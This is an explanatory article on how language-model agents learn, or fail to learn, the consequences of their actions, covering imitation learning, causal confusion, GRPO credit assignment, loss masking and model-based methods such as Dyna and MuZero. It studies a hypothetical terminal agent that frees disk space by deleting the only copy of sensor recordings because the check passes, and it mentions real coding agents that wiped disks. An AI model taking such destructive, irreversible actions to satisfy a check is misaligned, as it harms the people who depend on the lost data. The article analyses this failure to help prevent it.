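# How AI training lets models learn the consequences of their own actions

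## What it means for a model to know what its actions do

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its environment, acts on it and receives a response. Many recent agents are language models with access to tools. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model receives the output as text. Such an agent can improve by learning which commands tend to earn a good score, or by learning what the commands do. Both kinds of learning usually lead to the same behaviour, so they are hard to tell apart from outside until a command that scores well also breaks something.

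A model "knows" what an action does if, given the situation and the action, it assigns high probability to what would actually happen. This is a claim about prediction, and it does not imply that the model is conscious or cares about the outcome.

### Agents, states and world models

The basic terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system, or agent, learns to reach a goal by trial and error. The *state* is the actual condition of the environment, and the *observation* is the part of it the agent sees. A terminal agent, which works by typing commands into a computer's text console, sees much less than the full state. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper on training such agents, describes terminal output as a lossy projection of the machine's state. The output includes printed results, error messages and the contents of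 files the agent opens, but not the full filesystem or everything the machine is running.

The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in a situation. In a language-model agent, the policy is the neural network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). A command is a short string of tokens. A *rollout* is one recorded run of the agent, in which actions and observations alternate.

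The *transition function*, written P(s′|s,a), is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The agent is not given this function. A *world model* is any approximation of it, whether a separate program or information in the policy's own weights. In a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun, a Turing Award winner and executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, similarly defined a world model as something that takes the current state and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. A world model has to cover commands the agent has never run, including ones it should not run, so a log of what happened after past commands is not enough. LeCun's slides for the lecture, *World Models* (2026), call it a causal model that predicts the outcome of an *intervention*, meaning an action one chooses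 oneself rather than one observed in somebody else.

### How developers train a language model

Training usually begins with *pretraining*, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. LeCun estimates that a typical corpus contains about 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person reading nine hours a day about 400,000 years to read.

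*Imitation learning*, called supervised fine-tuning for language models, often comes next. The arithmetic is much the same, but the text is now a set of demonstrations, and the model learns to reproduce the actions in them. The demonstrator can be another model. For example, Shrivastava and colleagues start from several models, including a small open one that its developers fine-tuned on about 15,000 terminal sessions by GLM-4.6.

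In *reward training* the model attempts tasks itself. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at SSI, described this stage to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *Ilya Sutskever*. The model takes perhaps thousands or hundreds of thousands of actions to produce a solution, a grader scores the solution, and the score becomes the training signal for every action along the way. On a long task the model therefore learns nothing until the end. For the terminal agents in *ECHO*, the grader is a set of automatic tests, and the score is 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. The model reads the computer's replies, but the standard recipe does not train it to predict them.

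### An agent that needs disk space

In a hypothetical example of what can go wrong, a terminal agent is told to free at least 20 gigabytes on a server's full disk so that a nightly job can run. When the agent finishes, an automatic check measures the free space and gives a reward of 1 if there is enough and 0 otherwise. The agent finds three folders that are large enough.

| Folder the agent could delete | Space freed | What the deletion costs | Automatic check |
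|---|---|---|---|
| Package cache | 25 GB | Next to nothing: the system downloads the files again when it needs them | Pass |
| Build folder | 30 GB | About an hour of recompiling from source code that is still on the disk | Pass |
| Dataset | 60 GB | The only copy of two years of sensor recordings | Pass |

The reward is 1 in every row, so it doesn't distinguish the harmless deletion from the ruinous one. The damage is in the state, and the agent's next few observations give almost no sign of it. A successful deletion command normally prints nothing, and the next look at the disk shows more free space whichever folder is gone. An agent could therefore predict everything the terminal is about to print and still miss the loss of the recordings, which nobody notices until someone looks for them weeks later.

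### Predicting, using the prediction, and minding the harm

Saying that an agent "understands the consequences" of its actions can mean that it can predict what an action will do, that it uses this prediction when it chooses, or that it gives weight to the harm it foresees. A model can have the first of these abilities without the second, or the second without the third.

Decision theory offers a compact way to write the three down. An agent that plans would rate each action a by

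V(a) = Σ P̂(s′|s,a) · U(s′),

summing over the possible next states s′, and would take the action with the highest rating. P̂ is the agent's world model, its estimate of the true transition function. U says how good each resulting state is. Prediction is then a matter of how close P̂ comes to P, and use is a matter of whether the agent's choices really follow V. Whether harm counts depends on U. A language model need not carry out any such sum, but the formula shows where each failure would sit.

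A model can have an accurate P̂ without using it to choose its actions. For example, when asked in a separate conversation what deleting the dataset folder would do, the model correctly answers that the recordings would be gone for good. During the run it deletes the folder anyway, because in training the largest folder was nearly always the right one to remove.

Now suppose that the choice does follow V, and let U be 1 for passing the check, minus w times the harm, where the harm is 0 for clearing the cache, 0.1 for the build folder and 1 for the dataset. If w is 1, the ratings are 1, 0.9 and 0, and the agent clears the cache. If w is 0, all three ratings are 1. The agent still foresees the loss and consults its forecast, but it has no reason to avoid deleting the dataset, and any slight preference for freeing more space would lead it to do so. Better foresight would only make this agent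 more dependable at passing the check.

An agent can also care about harm but fail to predict it. If w stays at 1 but the agent wrongly believes there is a 95 per cent chance that a backup exists, the expected harm of deleting the dataset falls to 0.05. The rating for deleting it rises to 0.95, above the build folder's 0.9, so if the cache is empty, the agent deletes the dataset.

So the same bad command can have quite different causes, and they call for different repairs. Good behaviour is just as ambiguous. An agent that leaves the dataset alone may have foreseen the loss, or its developers may have used suppression training, which makes marked outputs less likely without teaching what they would have caused. Success on tasks is no sure guide either: Shrivastava and colleagues found that ordinary reward training raised their agents' success rates while their predictions of terminal output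 barely improved. (That leaves open how much the models could already predict before reward training began, and how much of it the tasks required.)

LeCun's slides, unusually, separate the three. His proposed agent has a world model that predicts outcomes, a search procedure that looks for actions predicted to accomplish the task, and "guardrail objectives" that penalize unsafe ones. If such an agent deleted the dataset, an engineer could at least inspect each part separately. A language model uses one set of weights for everything, so finding out which ability is missing takes experiments.

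### Can a language model learn consequences at all?

Researchers disagree about how much of this a language model can acquire. The best-known optimistic statement dates from March 2023, when Patel asked Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, whether a system that learns to predict human text could ever do more than match humans. Sutskever answered that a network cannot become really good at guessing the next token without understanding "the underlying reality" that produced it. He argued, roughly, that text has statistical regularities because something in the world produced them, so a network has to capture whatever that is to compress them really well. For human writing, he said, this includes people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. He thought a network that had captured this much could even extrapolate to an imaginary person with more insight than anyone in the data.

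Sutskever was talking about people and what they write, and did not claim that a model foresees the effects of its own commands. Shrivastava and colleagues say they borrow his view and apply it to agents. They argue that a model that predicts terminal output well has to keep track of which files its commands created and which tests they broke. Sutskever's later remarks are more guarded. In 2025 he described pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text", and added that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. His example was a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. A programmer who foresaw what each edit would do would not repeat this cycle for long.

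In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that human text can take a system only as far as what humans already know, so agents must learn mainly from what happens when they act. They object in particular to rewards based on human "prejudgement", where an expert rates an answer before anyone has tried it, such as by judging a cake recipe without tasting the cake. They want "grounded" rewards that measure the effects of an agent's actions, along with a world model that the agent corrects when its predictions fail. For instance, a health assistant would predict how recommending a gym will change a user's sleep and heart rate, then check that prediction against the measured changes.

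The hypothetical disk check is a grounded reward in this sense, since it measures the actual free space on a disk, yet the agent that destroyed the recordings still passes it. A human who read the command beforehand would probably have objected. Silver and Sutton offer a partial solution, which is to combine many signals in the reward and adapt it to the user's feedback over time. A complaint about lost data would then eventually affect the reward, but only after the recordings were gone.

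When Patel suggested in *Richard Sutton* in September 2025 that language models already contain good world models, Sutton replied that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel objected that a model will offer a prediction if asked how a user is likely to respond. Sutton did not accept this as prediction "in the substantive sense", because the model will not change when events turn out otherwise. They disagree partly about what "prediction" means. A model whose weights never change again can still predict if that means putting the right probabilities on what follows an action, but not if it means being open to correction by what follows, however accurate its answers. Patel's larger point was that imitation might supply a useful starting point for learning from experience. Sutton rejected that too, arguing that researchers who start from human knowledge have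 tended to get stuck there. His essay with Silver is more accommodating, allowing an agent to use a language model's internal computations to simulate the consequences of its actions.

LeCun makes the strongest claim, though his wording varies. At Brown he said that "almost none" of today's agentic systems can predict the outcomes of their actions. He told the investor Annelies Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that language models are "completely incapable" of it. (Gamble's firm has a stake in AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build LeCun's alternative. Sutton, too, has since co-founded a company around his approach, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.) LeCun thinks that no amount of text will fix this, because the physical world is continuous and noisy and most of its detail is unpredictable. If you let go of a pen balanced on your hand, you can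 be sure that it will fall, but not in which direction. A network that has to predict every pixel of the fall wastes capacity on details that nobody can predict. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts its input into an abstract description that omits such details, then predicts only the next description. He would also replace most reinforcement learning with planning that uses the resulting model.

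"Completely incapable" is too strong if taken literally. *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds*, an article in The Decoder, reports on experiments in which language models predicted the next state of a text-based environment after an action. In a simulated household, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 77 per cent right with only three examples, and two much smaller models passed 99 per cent after training on records of interaction. But a simulated household with clear rules, described in words, is very different from the physical world that LeCun mostly talks about. The models also served as simulators for other agents in these tests, so a good score shows that a model can predict the results of actions, but not whether it uses those predictions when it acts itself.

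LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks that manipulating symbols is most of the work. It is not obvious whether this exception covers terminal agents, whose commands are symbols but can delete a dataset that people need. In an interview summarised by the Chinese-language financial site 鉅亨網 in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, LeCun says that a language model describing the effects of an action only reproduces patterns from its training text, and he mentions coding agents that have wiped a disk by mistake. The summary doesn't include what those agents would have answered if asked beforehand what the command would do, so they could have failed to foresee the loss, or they could have predicted it but not used the prediction.

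## What a model can learn from records of other people's actions

Pretraining text and demonstrations record what people or other models have done, and they contain a lot of information about cause and effect. For example, a manual explains what a deletion command does, and a forum thread describes what happened when somebody ran it in the wrong folder. Such information presumably helps explain how a language model could predict most of the next states in a simulated household after only three examples.

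Demonstrations are narrower. Each one contains a situation, the action the demonstrator chose and what happened next, but not what would have happened after any other action. A competent administrator who needs 20 gigabytes clears the package cache. A thousand such sessions contain a thousand cleared caches and no lost recordings. (One training method, Early Experience, has the model try the other actions itself.)

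Imitation learning also uses only part of what the demonstrations contain. Developers use a *loss mask* to choose which tokens in a rollout count towards training. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) follows the common practice of masking out the environment's replies, so the model gets no more direct practice at predicting them than it does in standard reward training.

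### Observing a deletion and causing one

A record can also mislead about the actions it does contain. Suppose the sensor dataset has a backup on 30 of every 100 servers. Experts who need space first phone the storage team to ask about a backup, and they delete the dataset only if there is one. The terminal log doesn't include the phone call. For 100 servers, it contains 30 deletions, and the dataset was recoverable after each one. If an agent copies the deletion on all 100 servers without making the call, 30 datasets are recoverable and 70 are gone.

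Causal inference has a notation for the difference. P(recovery | delete) is the chance of recovery given that one sees a deletion in the log, and here it is 1. P(recovery | do(delete)) is the chance of recovery if one makes the deletion happen regardless of the reasons people normally have for it, and here it is 0.3. The backup is a *confounder*, because it affects both whether the experts delete and whether recovery works. To get the effect of the intervention, one averages over the confounder at its ordinary frequency:

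P(recovery | do(delete)) = 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3.

An agent that relies on the log would expect no harm from deleting the dataset, although the true expected harm is 0.7. More logs from the same experts wouldn't correct this error, because every deletion in them would be recoverable too. Adding a line to each log to record that a backup exists would correct it.

### A model that mistakes its own actions for evidence

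Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue in the DeepMind report *Shaking the foundations* that sequence models are prone to a version of this error when they act. A sequence model predicts each item from everything before it, including its own earlier outputs once it starts acting. If it learned from experts who had information the model lacks, it will treat its own actions as evidence about that information, just as it would treat the experts' actions.

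The smallest example from Ortega and colleagues has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The model learns from records that omit the prize's location, so in its data the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half. The researchers call this a self-delusion. The disk agent would make the same mistake if it typed the deletion command and then treated that command as a sign that a backup exists.

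The error can persist even when the results contradict it. A second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert is noisy, choosing the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, to a third of what they were (0.25/0.75). But if the model treats its own choice as an expert's, the choice multiplies those odds by six (0.6/0.1). Overall the odds double, so the model grows more confident in machine 3 after losing on it. Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs with this error, and in two of them the model settled on a wrong machine. When the model instead treated its past actions as interventions, it was choosing the best machine almost every time by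 the end of all three runs.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy, which they call *counterfactual teaching*, is to let the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact stands by. At each step the model chooses an action, and the expert then reveals what they would have done. Training penalises the model for giving the expert's action too low a probability, but the run continues from the action the model took. The model's own choices add no information about the hidden fact, so it learns to draw conclusions only from what follows them. Demonstrations alone cannot in general provide this training, because a record no longer applies once the model departs from the recorded action. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's action doesn't help, since the hidden fact may have been different there.

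Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the delusion disappears or becomes negligible if the model's observations reveal the hidden fact, or nearly do. Real language models show some sign of the predicted behaviour. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that smaller models tend to repeat the most frequent action in their context even when it earns little, and attributes this to supervised pretraining. Gemma2 27B didn't do this, but it settled too early on the best option it had tried. Simple copying would also produce such repetition, so the result doesn't prove that the models draw the false inference.

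### Copying the wrong cause

Imitation can go wrong even when the model can see all the relevant facts. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts the driver's braking very well, the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. With the dashboard covered, the same network learns to attend to the pedestrian and drives well.

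De Haan and colleagues tested imitation learners on standard control tasks and Atari games, adding the demonstrator's previous action to the learner's input. Learners given this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as ordinary learners, or never did. In Pong, such a learner predicted the expert's actions on unseen demonstrations more accurately than the ordinary learner but scored worse when it played. The paper also cites a similar result from an earlier study of simulated driving. A network given the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations more accurately than one without them, but it drove 145 units of distance, compared with 269, and had nearly twice as many collisions. Low error on held-out demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that an imitator has learned why the expert acted as it did.

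They intervene to find out which inputs the expert responds to. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off, which in effect gives a separate policy for each guess about what those inputs are. Then they either ask the expert what to do where these policies disagree, or run the policies and see which earns the most reward. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on a form of the problem that it calls widely prevalent, in which the imitator mostly repeats the previous action. Language-model agents could have this problem too, because they can usually see all their earlier commands. Lauffer and colleagues found that open models get stuck reading the same files repeatedly, but they did not test whether this problem was the cause.

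### How small errors grow

An imitator that has learned the right causes will still make occasional mistakes, and a mistake can put it in a situation that no demonstration covers. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard analysis. Suppose a task takes T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability, averaged over the expert's own runs, that the learner would choose a different action from the expert. Then the learner's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

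For T = 50 and an average error rate of ε = 0.01, the limit is 25 steps, or half of the task. The loss can be this large because all of the error could fall on the first step, giving the learner a 50 per cent chance of going wrong immediately and never recovering. If the risk is 1 per cent at every step and the learner never recovers from its first mistake, the expected loss is about 11 steps. If it recovers at once from each mistake, the expected loss is half a step.

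The square in T²ε arises because ε is measured in the expert's situations, while the learner has to act in its own. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner runs, the expert labels every situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken, the learner retrains on all the labels gathered so far, and the process repeats. If ε now stands for the error rate in the learner's own situations, the extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For the same numbers, this limit is 0.5 when u = 1, 2.5 when u = 5, and 25 again if one mistake can ruin all 50 steps. The well-known improvement from T²ε to Tε therefore depends on mistakes being recoverable. An expert who takes over can recover from clearing the wrong cache, but cannot restore the deleted recordings.

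*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later narrowed the gap by showing that, for a given number of demonstrations, plain imitation can also achieve a shortfall that grows only in proportion to T. This holds when training uses the logarithmic loss (as language models do), one set of parameters covers all steps, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. If the expert's choices vary, the shortfall can again grow quadratically. Foster and colleagues also mostly assume that the learner's class of policies includes the expert's, which is false if the expert relies on a phone call that the learner never sees. They think the benefits of expert correction seen in practice are probably real and that existing theory is too coarse to explain them.

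Correction seems to help language-model agents. Lauffer and colleagues let a student model begin a software repair, then handed over to a stronger model at a random point in the first 30 turns. They kept the runs that passed the tests and trained the student only on the stronger model's part. Compared with training on the stronger model's complete runs, this raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by a relative 14 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) reports gains from a method closer to the original, in which student and teacher alternate within a run and the teacher supplies the labels. In both cases the student learns what an expert would do after a bad command, but it isn't trained to predict what the bad command will do.

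The calculation with a constant ε may underestimate how often some language models err. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues had models keep a running sum, supplied all the numbers, and planted wrong answers in the record of the models' earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were better than smaller ones at handling a long history, but not at handling one with errors. The suggested explanation is that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reward training may have shifted these models from continuing the text towards getting the task right, or that the models may have stopped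 referring to their earlier answers.

### Learning how to experiment

A passive learner may still be able to find out what its actions do. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model could learn *how to experiment* from records, then discover new causes once it was able to act. They built systems of five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others, and changed the connections for every episode. In each episode, an expert first changed each variable in turn and observed the rest. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best action based on what it had found. A network learned only by imitating these episodes.

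In all the training episodes, changing D had no effect on E, although the two could be correlated. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E. The imitator still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best ones more often than they matched any of four shortcuts, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. In a follow-up with ten variables, it learned to experiment only on those marked as relevant, even in combinations it had never seen. However, the imitator had to be able to intervene during the test, because observing was not enough.

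This is compatible with what Ortega and colleagues found. Lampinen's expert starts each episode without knowing the connections, and everything it later relies on is in the record, so its actions reflect no private knowledge that the imitator could misread. The disk experts, by contrast, relied on a phone call that was not logged. Written reasons can supply such missing information. In another experiment, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the data could not show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape chose by shape when the three features no longer pointed to the same object.

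Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four worked examples of experimenting to find which feature of an object earned a reward, and the answer was always one of two features. Chinchilla could then discover that a third feature was the right one, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The choices were few, and the researchers had selected examples that worked well on the two familiar features. They also say that active learning can be much more effective, and that the small, loop-free systems in their other tests are far simpler than most real ones. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), however, describes an earlier study in which imitation-trained agents failed on causal structures held out of training. Some experiments are also unsafe to run. An agent can safely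 look for a backup of a dataset, but deleting the dataset to see whether it comes back could lose the data permanently.

More recent models can often carry out such experiments. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave people and six language models a machine and four objects, some of which could switch it on. The rule was either "any", where one of the right objects was enough, or "all", where every one of them was needed. Participants chose their own tests, then had to name the right objects and the rule.

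| Learner | Fully correct, "all" rule | Fully correct, "any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average person, but most of the other models had trouble with the "all" rule, as people do to a lesser degree. Under that rule, people who ran their own tests identified the right objects 69 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for people who watched the same tests and results. Another group proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and they were right only 12 per cent of the time, perhaps partly because the mismatch was confusing.

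These scores cannot show how much of the models' skill came from records, because GPT-5 and the other reasoning models were also trained with rewards. Chinchilla is clearer evidence of what passive training alone can do, though it needed carefully chosen examples.

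## What reward alone teaches, and what a separate world model adds

Reward training removes one limit of demonstrations because the model acts for itself, so its rollouts include the results of commands no expert would have typed. How much the model learns from those results depends on how the training algorithm uses them.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm now common in training language-model agents. GRPO is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network alongside the policy to estimate how well each run is going. GRPO uses less compute because it drops the second network and compares several runs at the same task instead.

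### One GRPO update

An update begins with the current model attempting one task several times. The attempts differ because the model samples its tokens at random according to their probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each maths question, and Shrivastava and colleagues used 16 rollouts for each terminal task. A grader then scores every attempt.

The algorithm turns these scores into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse a rollout did than its group. A rollout with reward r gets the advantage

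A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose that 2 of 8 rollouts pass the tests. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (The example code in Wolfe's *Agentic World Models*, a newsletter article, uses a standard deviation that divides by 7 instead of 8, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The rarer the success, the more it counts:

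| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the weights. Every token that the model wrote in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. A positive advantage pushes the token's probability up, and a negative one pushes it down. To stop one batch from changing the model too much, GRPO computes ρ, the token's new probability divided by its old one, and maximises

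min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where "clip" replaces a ρ outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, a token from a successful run that started at a probability of 0.10 gets no further push above 0.12. In a failed run, the push stops below 0.08. The original version also penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

*FIPO* (2026), which proposes a different algorithm, points out that GRPO gives every step in a run the same credit, regardless of what the step contributed. If the agent runs a pointless command in a successful run, training makes that command more likely too. This effect partly cancels out over many groups, because pointless commands also appear in failed runs.

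If all 8 rollouts fail, every advantage is zero, and only the penalty for drifting still changes the weights, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. This happens often on hard tasks. An agent that solves a task once in 50 attempts will fail all 16 attempts in a group 72 per cent of the time. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, often fewer than 15 per cent of rollouts succeeded. Developers can partly work around this. *Rewarding the Unlikely* collects rollouts with non-zero advantages until it has a full batch. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) is about dividing attempts better among questions, because a fixed 8 per question can be too few for a hard question and more than an easy one needs. Both methods help the algorithm find differences in reward, but neither uses what the environment returned during the failures.

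### The disk-space agent under GRPO

In the disk-space example, deleting the cache, the build folder or the dataset earns the same reward of 1. If all the rollouts in a group make one of these deletions, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

The problem is worse when some rollouts fail. Suppose that three rollouts clear the cache, one deletes the build folder, two delete the dataset of recordings, and two free too little space. The six that pass the check each get +0.58, including the two that deleted the dataset. Training therefore makes deleting the dataset more likely, and it reinforces each of those two rollouts as strongly as each one that cleared the cache.

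A better check would also look for the recordings and give those two rollouts a reward of 0. Four of the eight would then succeed, giving the successes an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. But a rollout that destroyed the recordings would get the same −1 as one that freed too little space, so the number doesn't indicate what went wrong. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per rollout, while the terminal's replies can be thousands of tokens long.

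### Reading the replies without learning to predict them

Those replies are in the rollout, but a mask excludes them from the training loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reward training, describes the usual rule. Training multiplies each token's loss by a mask value, which is 1 for the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and 0 for tool results and retrieved passages. The replies stay in the model's context, so training can still improve how the model responds to an error message it has just read.

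Developers have reasons for leaving the replies out. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, warns that training on them would make the model memorise the contents of particular databases, and that tokens the model never chose would corrupt the policy update. With the numbers above and no mask, for example, the computer's reply in a failed run would get an advantage of −0.58, like everything else in that run. Training would then make the model less likely to predict the error message that the command actually produced, which is the opposite of learning what the command does.

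*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the mask's effect on a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions with a search engine. The model's average score on seven question sets was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it. *Tool-Star* (2025) removed the mask from a 3-billion-parameter model that used several tools, and the reward quickly collapsed to −1. The paper notes that earlier work with a single tool had found otherwise, and suggests that feedback from several tools may make training less stable. These results are good evidence against applying the reward signal to the environment's replies, but not against adding a separate prediction loss, which would raise the probability of the actual reply whether or not the run succeeded.

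### What reward can teach about effects indirectly

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, write that standard reinforcement learning optimises actions for reward "without learning their consequences". They blame this for agents' trouble with invalid operations, irreversible changes and delayed failures. Their description of standard reinforcement learning is fair to the training signal but probably understates what the model learns, because reward can also teach it about consequences indirectly.

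PPO's second network is one of them. It learns a *value function*, V(s), which estimates how much reward is still to come from the current situation. The algorithm can then judge a single command by how the estimate changes:

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s).

(This omits the discount that most versions apply to later rewards.) If the estimated chance of passing was 0.6 before a command and 0.2 after it, and the command earned no reward, then δ is −0.4. PPO combines these differences over the following steps, so it can penalize one command in a run where GRPO would penalize all of them equally.

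To make good estimates, the value network has to learn which situations lead to success. It therefore learns about consequences, but only those that affect the reward. When the agent deletes the dataset, the value estimate goes up because the disk now has plenty of space. Developers also usually discard the value network after training, so the finished agent cannot use it.

It isn't clear that the finer credit helps much in practice either. Jin and colleagues trained four models with both PPO and GRPO. PPO did much better on one model (0.431 against 0.350), and GRPO was ahead by about 0.01 on the other three. GRPO's training reward also collapsed after many steps, while PPO's remained stable.

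A model can also learn from its own written predictions. Its reasoning has a mask of 1, so a sentence such as "the system will download these files again" receives the run's advantage. If accurate forecasts lead to better choices, the runs containing them will score better on average and training will favour such forecasts. However, the reward depends on how the run ended, not on whether the forecast came true. A false claim that the dataset has a backup gets +0.58 if the disk check passes, and a correct warning gets a negative advantage if the run fails for some other reason. *R-Search* (2025) masks retrieved documents but similarly trains on the evidence the model writes after reading them. That evidence describes results the model has already seen, so the model practises using replies rather than predicting them.

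Training on long tasks pushes a model harder to look ahead. Suppose a repair needs the compiled files at step 12. An agent that deleted the build folder at step 2 will run out of time, so rollouts that kept the folder will get more reward. The model might learn from this that recompiling takes an hour, or it might only learn to leave build folders alone. If the tasks vary enough that deleting the folder is sometimes the best move, the simple rule will fail and an agent that can work out the effects of deleting it will do better. Researchers have found planning inside networks that learned the puzzle game Sokoban from reward alone. But reward only pushes the agent to learn effects that change the reward somewhere in training. If none of its tasks needs the recordings, the agent won't learn about them, however many steps it takes.

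It is also possible that reward training mostly brings out what a model could already do. After GRPO, the *DeepSeekMath* model's most common answer among several samples was right more often, but the chance that at least one sample was right didn't rise. The paper tentatively suggests that training made the model favour correct answers it could already produce, without improving its underlying abilities. This result comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model doing maths, where there is no environment to learn about, but it fits with Shrivastava and colleagues' finding that GRPO barely improved their agents' predictions of terminal output.

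### Learning a model and practising inside it

All the methods so far are *model-free*, meaning that the policy changes in response to reward and no part of the system is dedicated to predicting what an action leads to. In *model-based* learning, the agent learns a world model and uses it to work out which actions are good. The difference matters when circumstances change. If a colleague says that the software must ship in ten minutes, an hour of recompiling would miss the deadline. A model-based agent can re-evaluate its options immediately, while a purely model-free one needs new runs with new rewards.

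Sutton's Dyna, from around 1990, is a simple early example. After each real step, the agent records that action a in state s led to state s′ and reward r. It also updates Q(s,a), its estimate of the total reward to expect after taking a in s:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)].

Here α sets the size of the correction, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Dyna then picks states and actions it has already experienced, looks up their predicted outcomes in its model, and applies the same update to these simulated steps.

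In a corridor ten steps long with a reward at the end, an ordinary learner using this update improves only its estimate for the last step when it first reaches the reward. On the next trip it improves the estimate for the step before, and so on, so it takes ten trips to improve the estimate at the entrance. Dyna can use simulated steps to improve the estimates all the way back to the entrance after the first trip. However, its model is a table of states, which is unworkable for a computer screen or a server.

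### MuZero and the effects it can leave out

DeepMind's MuZero replaced the table with neural networks. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero turns an observation, such as an image of the board, into a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. One learned function takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and the expected reward. Another takes a hidden state and returns its value and the moves that look promising. To choose a move, MuZero uses these functions to build a tree of imagined moves, exploring the promising branches more deeply, then normally plays whichever first move the search tried most often.

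MuZero trains on stretches of its own past games, running its model through the actions it took. It adjusts the networks so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the predicted values match how the games later turned out, and the predicted moves match those its search ranked highest. This was enough for superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, and for the best results on Atari games at the time.

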